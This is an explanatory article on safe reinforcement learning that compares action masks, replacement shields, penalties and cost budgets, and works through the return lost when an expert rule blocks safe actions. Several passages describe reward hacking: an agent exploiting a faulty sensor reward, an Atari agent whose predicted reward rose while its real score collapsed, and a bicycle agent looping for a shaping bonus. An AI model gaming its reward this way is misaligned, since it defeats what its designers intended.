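# When Expert Safety Rules Block Safe Actions in Reinforcement Learning

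## Expert rules, rewards and the two ways a rule can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. It suits tasks where people can score the outcome but can't write down the best behaviour in advance, such as flying a delivery drone or running a hot-water tank cheaply. The drawback is that the program has to make errors in order to learn from them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee safety, either during training or afterwards.

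Experts therefore supply rules. For example, a plant engineer might forbid the controller to open an inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, or a warehouse manager might forbid a robot to cross the loading bay. Such rules are coarse, and one broad enough to catch the dangerous actions usually forbids some harmless ones too. Blocking those harmless actions can make no difference, or it can prevent the agent from completing its task, and sometimes it causes harm. The outcome depends on what the rule blocks and how the engineers enforce it.

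### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. A learning program, called the agent, acts on its environment, which is everything outside it. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, such as the position of a robot or the fluid level in a tank. The agent picks an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward, rₜ₊₁. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent picks action a in state s.

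Training aims at the highest expected return. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an early paper on blocking unsafe actions, define the return as the discounted sum of future rewards. With the first move's reward at full value, that is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward received on the k-th move is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. When γ is below 1, a positive reward is therefore worth less if it arrives later, even if nothing else goes wrong.

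The later formulas also use V⋆(s), the highest expected return the agent can get from state s, and Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Many agents learn by estimating Q from experience, so they have no data for estimating the Q of an action that never runs.

### The table of errors

An expert rule is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the rule forbids action a in state s and 0 if it does not. Experts may write the rule by hand, or engineers may train it on the experts' judgements. A second function, u(s, a), equals 1 if the action is actually unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The rule is needed because nobody knows u for every state and action.

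| | Action is unsafe (u = 1) | Action is safe (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule marks it (m = 1)** | Correct refusal | False alarm (over-blocking) |
| **Rule lets it through (m = 0)** | Missed hazard | Correct permission |

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), which concerns hand-written rules for denying access to a computer system, argues against combining the two errors into one rate. In that setting, a false alarm can only force a denial, so it counts as an availability problem. Only missed hazards lead to unsafe grants, so the rate of unsafe grants can't exceed the rate of missed hazards. The combined rate therefore neither bounds the danger nor serves as a proxy for it. The same argument applies to learning agents, except that a robot barred from one action has to take another, as discussed below.

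Much of the research literature deals with rules that can err in only one direction. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a verification program checks each action against a model of the system and permits it only if it can prove the action safe. The program may block safe actions, but it won't permit unsafe ones as long as the model covers everything relevant to safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a shield, meaning a check between agent and environment, sound if the agent behind it always meets the safety requirement, and minimally interfering if it stops an action only when executing it would make that guarantee impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims both properties for a shield computed from a learned model, and describes an earlier design as sound but overly conservative. An expert's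 rule of thumb has no guarantee of either property, so it may block safe actions and permit unsafe ones, and nobody knows how many of each.

The table also misses some dangers that come from failing to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) reports that 56.92% of all runs of the language model GLM-5.3 on the SusVibes test set left a safety duty unfulfilled, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. Another language model labelled the runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A rule can express a duty by marking every action except the required one, but then the expert has to know in which state that action is required.

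### Safe relative to what comes next

The table's columns also need a definition, because whether an action is safe depends on what can happen after it. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe, in the strict sense, only if the agent can keep avoiding unsafe states afterwards, whatever the environment does. In their drone example, flying into one cell is unsafe even though it contains no obstacle, because the wind can then push the drone into a building whether it flies north or east.

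Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds 100 litres. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, 0 to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. At 93 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99, so their shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93. An expert who looked only one second ahead might set the limit at 97 and miss the hazards between 93 and 97. An overly cautious expert might set it at 80, and every refusal between 80 and 93 would be a false alarm.

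The right limit depends on how soon the valve can close again. If it could close after one second, opening it at 95 litres would be safe, and the limit of 93 would block a safe action. The same rule can therefore be correct for one machine and too strict for another that can stop sooner.

The limit also depends on how strictly "safe" is defined. The strict definition counts opening the valve at 95 litres as unsafe, even though the inflow may well be slow and the tank would often not overflow. A softer definition allows an action if the probability of later disaster stays below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes this risk for every state-action pair and uses the threshold to decide whether to allow the action. In a grid world with a slippery cliff, the threshold (0.01 or 0.001) determined how far the agent had to stay from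 the lava. Anyone counting false alarms therefore has to specify first which threshold determines whether an action is safe.

Better experts cannot remove every false alarm, because different physical situations can look the same to the system. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) discusses this problem, called state aliasing. A rule that works from the same input must flag an action as unsafe in both situations or in neither. If the action is safe in only one of them, the rule will either flag the safe action or miss the unsafe one.

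### The delivery robot

The calculations in the following sections all use one example. A robot has to bring a parcel to a door. It receives a reward of 100 on arrival and nothing before, and the discount factor is 0.95. The short route takes 4 moves. The detour branches off after the first move and takes 10 moves in total.

```
start → junction → A → B → door                 4 moves
            ↘ D1 → D2 → … → D8 → door          10 moves
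```

The robot can also brake, which uses up one move and leaves it where it is. The outcome of every move is certain. The expert rule marks only one action, going straight on at the junction, which is the second move of the short route. Unless a later section changes the example, this move is safe, so the mark is a false alarm.

### Four ways to enforce a rule

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods into three groups: changing the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking actions at runtime. Blocking can happen before or after the agent chooses an action, so there are four ways to build a rule into learning.

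An action mask removes the marked actions before the choice. In the formula that Krasowski and colleagues use, marked actions get probability zero and the others grow in proportion until they sum to one:

πₘ(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), with the sum over the unmarked actions b.

At the junction, the masked robot can turn off or brake but cannot go straight on, so it never learns where going straight leads, however long it trains. It therefore cannot tell a false alarm from a correct refusal. Krasowski and colleagues add that an agent left with only one or a few actions cannot learn properly because it has nothing to compare.

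Replacement lets the agent choose any action but swaps a marked action for another before it reaches the environment. The substitute may be a fixed fallback such as braking or landing, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests for states where no safe action remains. It may also be a random permitted action or, when actions are quantities like a steering angle, the nearest permitted one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the permitted action with the highest learned value.

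When a shield replaces an action, the robot needs a rule for what to learn from the result, a problem that masks avoid. Suppose the robot picks "straight on" and the shield brakes instead. Krasowski and colleagues list four options, none of which teaches the robot that the door was three moves away. The robot can credit the reward to "straight on", which then looks as good as braking. It can do the same but subtract a penalty, so that "straight on" looks worse than braking. It can credit the reward to "brake", as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, and learn nothing about "straight on". If it initially rated that move highly, it may keep choosing it and keep standing still. The fourth option is to record both the penalised choice and the executed action.

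A penalty leaves the action available but lowers its reward. When the agent takes a marked action, it receives r − p·m(s, a), where p is the size of the penalty. The robot can still go straight on and reach the door, but it loses p on the way, and whether it settles on the short route depends on how large p is. The agent therefore collects evidence about the marked move, but it normally sees only the combined reward, so it can't tell a penalty for a harmless move from real damage of equal size.

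The last method keeps the two accounts apart. Constrained learning leaves the reward as it is, counts marked actions as a cost, and searches for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected count within a budget d:

E[Σ m(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, with the sum over one episode.

A false alarm then uses up budget on a harmless move. The robot can take the short route every time if the budget is one marked action per delivery, but not at all if the budget is zero.

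Penalties and budgets allow the agent to take a forbidden action, so it can gather evidence against a mistaken rule. But they also allow unsafe actions when the rule is right. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues see these softer methods as suited to settings where an unsafe action does no major damage, and note that they can be unsafe, especially early in training. A hard block protects from the first step, but it prevents the agent from ever learning that a blocked action was safe.

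A missed hazard has much the same effect under all four methods. The rule does not mark the action, so nothing intervenes, and the agent learns to avoid it only if the reward reflects the damage. False alarms can make such accidents more likely because the mask formula moves probability from marked actions to unmarked ones, including any hazards the expert overlooked. If the robot's detour crossed an icy ramp that no rule mentioned, the false alarm at the junction would send the robot over the ice. In an access system, a denial ends the request, but a robot blocked from one action still takes another.

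### Actions blocked and return lost

Two measures of over-blocking are easy to confuse. The first is the share of safe actions that the rule blocks, which is the number of state-action pairs with m = 1 and u = 0 divided by the number with u = 0. The second is the return lost, V⋆(s₀) − V⋆ₘ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and V⋆ₘ is the best expected return under the rule. Both values should exclude truly unsafe actions, so that return available only through those actions doesn't count as lost, and both should use the original reward without penalties.

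The measures can differ widely on the robot's map, which has thirteen moves, not counting braking. Marking the move from D3 to D4 blocks one of the thirteen without reducing the reward, because the best policy never uses that move. Marking the first move also blocks one of the thirteen, but it prevents the robot from delivering the parcel. The effect of the rule at the junction is between these two.

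Some recent designs account for this when choosing what to forbid. The algorithm in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) starts by permitting everything. It then removes one action in one state at a time until the certified risk from the start falls within a set limit, giving priority to removals that keep the goal reachable. On a grid of 49 cells, the resulting shield blocked access to the hazard and left a route to the goal. Blocking every move out of the starting cell would also have kept the agent away from the hazard, but the agent could not have completed the task.

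Counting refusals in a log measures neither quantity. A robot that has learned to take the detour at the junction triggers no refusals, but it still travels farther on every delivery.

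## What theory says a wrongly blocked action costs

The rule at the junction forbids a safe move, and the discount factor determines how much return the robot loses as a result. On the short route, the robot collects its reward of 100 on the fourth move, so the return is 0.95³ × 100 = 85.7. On the detour, it collects the same reward on the tenth move, so the return is 0.95⁹ × 100 = 63.0. With a hard block at the junction, the detour is the best route available, and the robot loses 22.7 per delivery, about a quarter of the short route's return.

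Few real problems are small enough for anyone to compute both returns exactly, so theorists look for upper bounds on the loss that require less information, and for conditions under which the loss is zero.

### An upper limit on the loss

Suppose for now that V⋆ and Q refer only to safe actions and that the rule blocks every unsafe action. Where the rule also blocks the best safe action, the agent has to take a substitute. Suppose that every state has a permitted action whose Q is at most δ below that of the best safe action.

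If the rule applied to a single move, the agent would lose at most δ. But the rule stays in force, so the agent may lose up to δ again on the next move, which counts as γδ from the start, and up to γ²δ on the move after that. The sum is

V⋆(s₀) − V⋆ₘ(s₀) ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss is at most 20 times the largest loss on any one move.

This limit follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) uses the lemma for the same comparison, between the best policy with all actions and the best policy with a restricted set. For any policy π that obeys the rule, the lemma gives the loss exactly:

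V⋆(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V⋆(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ], with the sum over all steps from t = 0.

The term in the inner brackets is the gap between the best safe action and the action that π takes. The total loss is the sum of these gaps, with later gaps discounted more.

At the junction, going straight on is worth 0.95² × 100 = 90.25, because three moves remain. Turning off leaves nine moves and is worth 0.95⁸ × 100 = 66.3. The gap is 23.9, so the upper limit is 23.9 / 0.05 = 478, which is useless here because the whole delivery is worth only 85.7. The limit is so loose because it assumes a loss of 23.9 on every future move, whereas the robot meets the forbidden move once per delivery. The lemma counts the gap once, discounted by one step, and gives the right answer, 0.95 × 23.9 = 22.7.

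In other cases the loss equals the limit. Suppose the rule forbids the robot's first move, so that it can only brake. Braking once would delay the parcel by one move and lower the return from 85.7 to 81.5, a gap of about 4.3. Dividing the unrounded gap by 0.05 gives a limit of 85.7, and the robot loses all of that because it faces the same block after every brake. So a small gap that the agent can't get past may reduce the return more than a large one that it meets once.

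Braking also shows how a designer can pick the wrong substitute. The robot may also brake at the junction, and the Q-value of braking there is 0.95 × 90.25 = 85.7, well above the 66.3 for turning off. (With braking as the substitute, the upper limit falls to 90.25, still about four times the actual loss.) But a robot that followed these Q-values would stand at the junction forever, because the 85.7 is calculated as if it could go straight on after braking, which the rule still forbids. With the rule in force, braking once and then turning off is worth only 63.0. A designer who chooses substitutes by value therefore has to calculate the values with the block in place.

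### Thirty dead ends and one door

The loss is zero if the rule allows every action that at least one optimal safe policy takes along its path, whatever the rule forbids elsewhere, because every gap on that path is then zero.

The loss in return depends on which safe actions a rule blocks, not just how many. Suppose the corridor at A had thirty side doors, each leading to an empty closet, and a manager forbade the robot to enter any of them. The rule would contain thirty false alarms, but the return would still be 85.7. If the manager instead forbade only the last door, which the parcel has to go through, the rule would contain one false alarm and the return would be zero.

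Some algorithms remove actions deliberately, to make learning easier. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) gives the agent a signal that marks the actions no optimal policy would choose in a given state. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q from experience, still converges, provided that the signal never marks an action that belongs to any optimal policy. Keeping the actions of just one optimal policy would be enough to preserve the return.

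It is hard to know in advance whether an action belongs to an optimal policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) offers a test for environments whose probabilities are partly unknown. It compares the return that the agent can guarantee from the current state with the most it could get after taking the action. If the guaranteed return is higher, the designer can delete the action without loss. By this test, the designer can delete visits to the closets. The robot can guarantee 95 from A, and a closet visit takes two moves there and back, which leaves at most 0.95² × 95 = 85.7. The test doesn't support deleting the action of going straight on at the junction, so it would have given the designer a reason to doubt the expert's rule. However, the test needs an estimate of the reward, and an expert who writes safety rules may never have seen the reward function.

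Two rules together can also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. If a room has two equally good doors, blocking either one alone causes no loss, but blocking both traps the robot. Two experts who each block a different door would miss this problem if each checked only their own rule.

### Blocking only what is unsafe

A designer who doesn't know the reward can still avoid all loss by never blocking a safe action, because then the best safe policy always remains available. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement minimum interference.

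They prove that their shields meet it, but only relative to the model from which they compute the shield. This model is an abstraction, a simplified description that has to include everything the real environment might do and may include more. If the shield forbids an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything seen so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment could be that one, so the shield has to block the action.

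The real environment may differ from the shield's model. For example, the water tank's limit of 93 litres assumes an inflow of up to 2 litres a second. If the pipe in a particular building never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second, three seconds of inflow add at most 4.5 litres, and the valve could safely open at 94.5 litres. Every refusal between 93 and 94.5 litres is a false alarm, even though the shield interferes as little as possible under its model. To remove these false alarms, the engineers would have to measure the pipe's flow.

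### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training under a least-restrictive shield does not reduce performance in the long run. The paper argues against a common view that safety filters inevitably reduce performance.

Oh and colleagues start with a failure set, the states that must never occur, such as an overflowing tank. They write Ω* for the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They count an action as safe if it can lead only to states in Ω*, which is the strict sense of safety used by Könighofer and colleagues.

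A perfect filter is a function φ(s, a) that takes the agent's choice and returns the action to execute. It has to meet two conditions for every state in Ω*:

1. The action it returns is always safe.
2. If the agent's choice is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Its first claim, which follows directly from the first condition, is that the agent never leaves Ω*, even at the start of training.

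The second claim is that learning still converges. To the agent, the filter is part of the environment, and the two together form an ordinary Markov decision process. So an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here, as long as its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold. Alshiekh and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2018. They added that a shield that picks replacement actions at random must keep the probabilities fixed, or the agent's environment would keep changing as it learns.

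The last claim concerns the return. The best achievable value of a state satisfies an equation that links it to the values of the states that follow. With the filter, the equation is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

For an ideal agent that considers only safe actions and needs no filter, it is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. As a ranges over all possible actions in the first equation, φ(s, a) is always a safe action by the first condition. Every safe action is included by the second condition, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. For a discount factor below 1 there is only one solution, so the two values are equal in every state of Ω*. A policy within ε of the best return in filtered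 training is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter stays on afterwards.

The filter still has to stay on, because the agent never experienced what unsafe actions do and its policy may propose them. The theorem covers only where learning ends up, not how quickly it gets there.

### Where the proof fails for an expert's rule

The expert's rule at the junction breaks the second condition. When the robot chooses the safe move "straight on", the filter returns "brake", so the filter can now output only two actions, braking and turning off. The maximum in the filtered equation is taken over these two actions, which lowers it at the junction from 90.25 to 66.3.

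The rest of the theorem still holds. The robot stays safe because every action it executes is still safe, and learning still converges, but to a policy that takes the detour.

A missed hazard breaks the first condition instead, and with it the promise of safety. An expert's rule of thumb can break both.

Oh and colleagues also tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to drive to a goal between pillars, or to circle quickly inside a walled square. They trained it with each of two learned filters and repeated each run with five random seeds. One filter simulated the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulation ended in a known safe state. With this filter the car never violated a constraint. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations,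 but fewer than occurred with the two comparison methods, an ordinary learner and one with a cost budget. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. On the circling task, the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than the ordinary learner.

The test supports the claim that filters need not reduce the return, but it is weaker evidence about over-blocking. Neither filter was provably least-restrictive. The simulating filter can block a safe action when its own fallback can't recover from it. For the other filter, the researchers tried several safety margins and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, which tends to eliminate margins that block too much. An expert who writes a rule in advance can't compare margins this way.

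### Filters that are nearly perfect

Real shields rely on estimates, so they usually err a little. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) studies what happens as the error shrinks. The agent is allowed a small probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state. The remaining allowance becomes part of the state, and with each action the agent must divide it among the possible next states. No next state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from there.

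If the designers know this lowest risk exactly, the shield doesn't reduce return. If they overestimate it to be cautious, the shield rejects some plans that would have stayed within p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss disappears as the overestimate shrinks to zero, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. Their theorem doesn't give the rate, so designers can't use it to judge whether a given overestimate is small enough.

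*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss for shields computed from a learned model. Under some technical conditions, the loss is at most 2Zε / (1 − γ), where Z is the largest possible reward and ε combines the errors. For the robot's rewards and discount factor, this comes to 4,000ε, so ε would have to be below about 0.006 to guarantee a smaller loss than the detour's. Part of ε is a term γᵀ, which comes from switching to an especially safe policy after T steps. This term alone falls below 0.006 only when T reaches about 100. But another part of ε grows with T, because errors in the model accumulate over a longer horizon, so such guarantees require a very accurate model.

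A designer can also compensate for estimation errors by loosening the limit, which avoids over-blocking but greatly weakens the safety guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that relies on a learned estimate of future cost, whose largest error is Δ. To ensure that the shield allows the best policy within a risk budget d, the designer has to raise the starting allowance to d + 2Δ. The guaranteed ceiling on the actual cost then rises to d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With a budget of 0.10, an error of 0.01 and a γ of 0.95, the ceiling is 0.32, more than three times the budget.

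### How often the rule interrupts a good policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) study what an agent can lose when a rule may block safe actions. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy, for example one that slows the robot down. It estimates how much more likely a later failure is if the agent takes its proposed action than if the backup policy acts instead. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the backup takes over. In the learner's data, the episode then ends with a reward of −1.

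After training, the agent acts without the intervention, so it has to learn to avoid the marked actions by itself. The agent of Oh and colleagues never has to. With rewards between 0 and 1, Wagener and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most

2/(1 − γ) · P(π*) + ε

Here ε measures how far the learning algorithm fell short of the optimum in training, and P(π*) is the discounted probability that the good policy π* would trigger the intervention. Over-blocking adds to the loss by raising P(π*). A rule that never interrupts π* adds nothing to the loss, even if it often stops bad policies.

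P(π*) counts interruptions but doesn't measure how much reward each one loses. On the robot's map, with all rewards divided by 100, the short route is worth 0.857. The rule interrupts it on the second move of every delivery, so P is about 0.9 and the limit is about 36. This is even looser than the limit from δ, because the formula doesn't include the value of the detour.

But π* can be any policy, including one that the rule never interrupts. If π* is the detour, P is zero, and the learned policy comes within ε of the detour's 0.630. The total loss compared with the short route is then at most 0.227 + ε, or 22.7 in the original units plus the shortfall from training. The guarantee therefore gives a useful figure when applied to the best policy that the rule never interrupts.

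The guarantee also requires the rule to leave at least one action unmarked in every state. Otherwise the best policy in training may still take marked actions, because the rewards it collects beforehand outweigh the penalty. Wagener and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They trained a simulated running robot with a simple rule based on the predicted height of one of its parts. The robot broke no constraint during training, but was consistently unsafe once they removed the intervention. When they trained it with rules that looked several steps ahead, it was safe without the intervention.

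### When a false alarm is worth its price

So far, each blocked action was either safe or unsafe. In practice, the expert often knows only that an action is sometimes dangerous. Suppose the way past the junction crosses a loading bay, and the robot can't see whether a forklift is coming. The bay is empty on most deliveries, but with probability q the robot hits a forklift, which does harm H. The fallback, here the detour, does the same harm with probability r. Blocking the action loses return L, which at the junction is the gap of 23.9.

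Permitting the move has an expected cost of qH. Blocking it costs L for certain, plus an expected rH. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when

qH > L + rH

or, after dividing by H, when q − r > L/H.

If a collision counts as 10,000 and the detour is risk-free, blocking is the better choice when q exceeds 0.24%. The table shows how this result changes with the two risks.

| Risk of going straight on (q) | Risk of the detour (r) | Expected cost of permitting | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
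|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 23.9 | Permit |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 23.9 | Block |
| 1% | 2% | 100 | 223.9 | Permit |
| 3% | 2% | 300 | 223.9 | Block |

In the second row, the rule is wrong 99 times in 100, but the warehouse is still better off with it. A high share of false alarms is therefore not a reason to reject a rule when the harm is large and the fallback is safe and sacrifices little. In the third row, the rule has the same share of false alarms but does more harm than it prevents, because the robot is more likely to have an accident on the detour than in the loading bay.

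SAILR makes much the same comparison. It intervenes when the action's risk exceeds the backup's by more than η, which corresponds to q − r > η. Wagener and colleagues argue that a rule based on q alone can be too cautious in states where the backup offers no protection either. The criterion suggests L/H as the threshold, but a single η can't match it in every state because L depends on the state.

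Above all, the criterion assumes that harm and reward share a common scale. Setting H at 10,000 means treating one collision as being as bad as losing a hundred full delivery rewards. That may be reasonable if the collision only dents a shelf. If it could injure a worker, many people would reject the comparison, and those who accept it may disagree widely about H. The break-even risk rises to 2.4% with H at 1,000 and falls to 0.024% with H at 100,000, so people who disagree about H can easily end up disagreeing about whether to have the rule at all.

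Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by treating failure as unacceptable regardless of return, which they liken to giving it an infinite penalty. Any positive q then justifies a block if the fallback is perfectly safe, however much return the agent loses. This works in their setting because an agent inside Ω* always has a risk-free action. Where every option carries some risk, an infinite H makes the return irrelevant, and the decision depends only on how q compares with r.

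The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. An operator who couldn't survive one large accident would want to block at a lower probability of harm. The formula also assumes that the harm is separate from any lost return. If a collision also ends the delivery, blocking gives up only slightly less, 23.0 instead of 23.9 at q = 1%. L must also reflect all other rules in force. If an earlier rule already closed the detour, blocking the junction would give up the whole 90.25.

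The probabilities are usually harder to obtain than L. An expert may put q at 1% when it is really 0.1%. Blocking then gives up 23.9 per delivery to prevent an expected harm of 10. The robot's records can reveal the mistake if the rule is a penalty or a cost budget, but not if it is a hard block.

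## What theory says about false alarms under penalties, shaping and cost budgets

If the expert imposes a penalty p on the marked move instead of blocking it, going straight on at the junction is worth 90.25 − p and taking the detour is still worth 66.3. The trained robot therefore takes the short route if p is below 23.9 and the detour if p is above it.

With p at 20, the false alarm does no harm. The robot receives the penalty on every delivery, but the penalty is only a training signal, and the parcel still arrives on the fourth move. With p at 30, the robot loses 22.7 per delivery, as it would under a hard block. These are the only two outcomes at this junction, and a designer who doesn't know the figure of 23.9 can't predict which one a given penalty will produce.

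### Setting the penalty to the expected harm

The obvious choice for p is the expected harm qH, the probability of an accident times the harm it would do. The robot then goes straight on whenever qH is less than the 23.9 it would lose by taking the detour. If the detour is harmless, this is the acceptance criterion from the previous section.

Setting the penalty this way has a practical advantage over a hard block, because the expert only has to estimate the risk and the harm. To decide whether to block an action, the expert would also have to know how much return the agent would lose, which depends on the reward function and the rest of the map. With a penalty, the agent works out that loss during training.

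If the detour is also risky, it needs its own penalty. Suppose H is 3,000, the risk is 1% straight on and 2% on the detour, and the expert sets a penalty of 30 for going straight on but none for the detour. The robot's return is then 60.25 for going straight on and 66.3 for the detour, so it takes the detour, which doubles the expected harm from 30 to 60. If the expert had also set a penalty of 60 for the detour, the robot would have gone straight on.

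### Large rewards override correct rules too

Experts rarely know q for each marked action, so they tend to set one penalty for all of them. Whether the agent obeys then depends on how much it gains by disobeying. Suppose the penalty is 30 and an urgent parcel earns 200 instead of 100. The gain from going straight on doubles to 47.8, which is more than the penalty, so the robot now ignores the mark. It does so whether or not forklifts cross the loading bay, because the parcel's urgency is unrelated to them.

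Discounting also makes the gain depend on distance. If the door were twenty moves farther away on both routes, the gain would shrink from 23.9 to 8.6. A penalty of 10, which is too small on the original map, would then send the robot round by the detour. In general, the agent overrides the rule where the reward is large and close, whether or not the rule is wrong there.

If the reward also subtracts the harm from real accidents, the robot disobeys a warning only when its gain exceeds qH + p, so a false alarm is easier to override than a correct warning. But to learn qH, the robot has to experience enough accidents at or near the marked move. The penalty also counts the harm a second time, so the trained robot requires p more gain than it should before making any marked move. An agent that stores its estimates in a neural network may also spread the penalty to similar valid actions, as happened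 in some of the experiments below.

### The argument for blocking

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the main argument for blocking actions rather than heavily penalizing them. Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposes learning the reward function from people's feedback. They note that some outcomes, such as injuring a bystander or cooking with a poisonous ingredient, are so harmful that an agent has to avoid them altogether. For these, they suggest learning which actions to block, because larger rewards later can compensate for a negative reward now.

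They are especially concerned about reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Suppose a faulty sensor at A gives the robot a reward of 100 for every move it spends there. Going straight on and then braking forever is worth 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. A penalty of 1,000, about forty times what is needed on the original map, would not keep the robot away from A, but a hard block at the junction would. Such flaws occur with learned rewards. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained on a fixed reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed. They add that errors in the agent's model of the world could make the problem worse.

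But nothing can override a hard block when the block is the mistake. If the manager forbids the last door, for example, a hard block stops every delivery, while under any penalty below 100 the robot takes the penalty and delivers on time. So the choice depends largely on whether the reward function or the rule is more likely to be badly wrong. The argument for hard blocks is strong for the tasks Leike and colleagues discuss, where people can't specify the reward reliably. It is much weaker for a warehouse where the value of a delivery is known exactly and nobody has checked the old list of forbidden moves.

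They acknowledge a drawback of their proposal: it requires people to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. Someone with a poor understanding will probably be cautious and mark too many actions as unsafe, and a hard block makes those errors permanent.

A designer might try to make a penalty work like a hard block by setting it so high that no reward can outweigh it. If no single reward exceeds 100, no return can exceed 2,000, so a penalty above 2,000 deters the trained robot from every marked move it can avoid. This gives up the advantages of both methods, because the false alarm at the junction causes the same loss of 22.7 as a hard block, and the robot can still make dangerous moves while it is learning.

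### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

False alarms under a penalty can reduce the return because a penalty can change which policy is best. Designers also use reward shaping, which adds rewards that hint at good behaviour to speed up learning, but careless hints can teach the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever.

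Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are harmless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added rewards cancel out over an episode. Discounted to the start, the first three are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

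γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term with γᵀ vanishes in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For episodes that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in every final state. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change which policy is best.

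The expert can write the rule at the junction this way by giving A a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of zero. Moving from the junction to A then adds 0.95 × (−50) = −47.5 to the reward. The next move, from A to B, adds +50, which is worth 47.5 at the junction and so cancels the penalty. The short route is still best and still returns 85.7, whereas an ordinary penalty of 47.5 would have made the robot take the detour permanently.

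The robot can't exploit the refund by waiting at A, either. Each brake there earns −47.5 + 50 = 2.5, so braking forever is worth 2.5 / 0.05 = 50, the same as leaving at once.

The false alarm therefore misdirects the robot only until it has learned about the refund. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with Q-values taken from the potential. So the expert's warning acts as a pessimistic first guess about A, which experience corrects. The correction can be slow if the robot rarely explores, because it has to enter A to find out that the guess was wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the potential affects the speed of learning but not the final policy.

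Correct warnings fade in the same way. If forklifts do cross the loading bay and the reward doesn't count collisions, the trained robot drives through the bay just as it would have without the expert's rule. If the reward does count collisions, the warning may prevent some early in training, but any lasting avoidance comes from the reward. The expert also can't attach the warning to a crash that ends the episode, only to the states leading up to it, because the potential must be zero where an episode ends.

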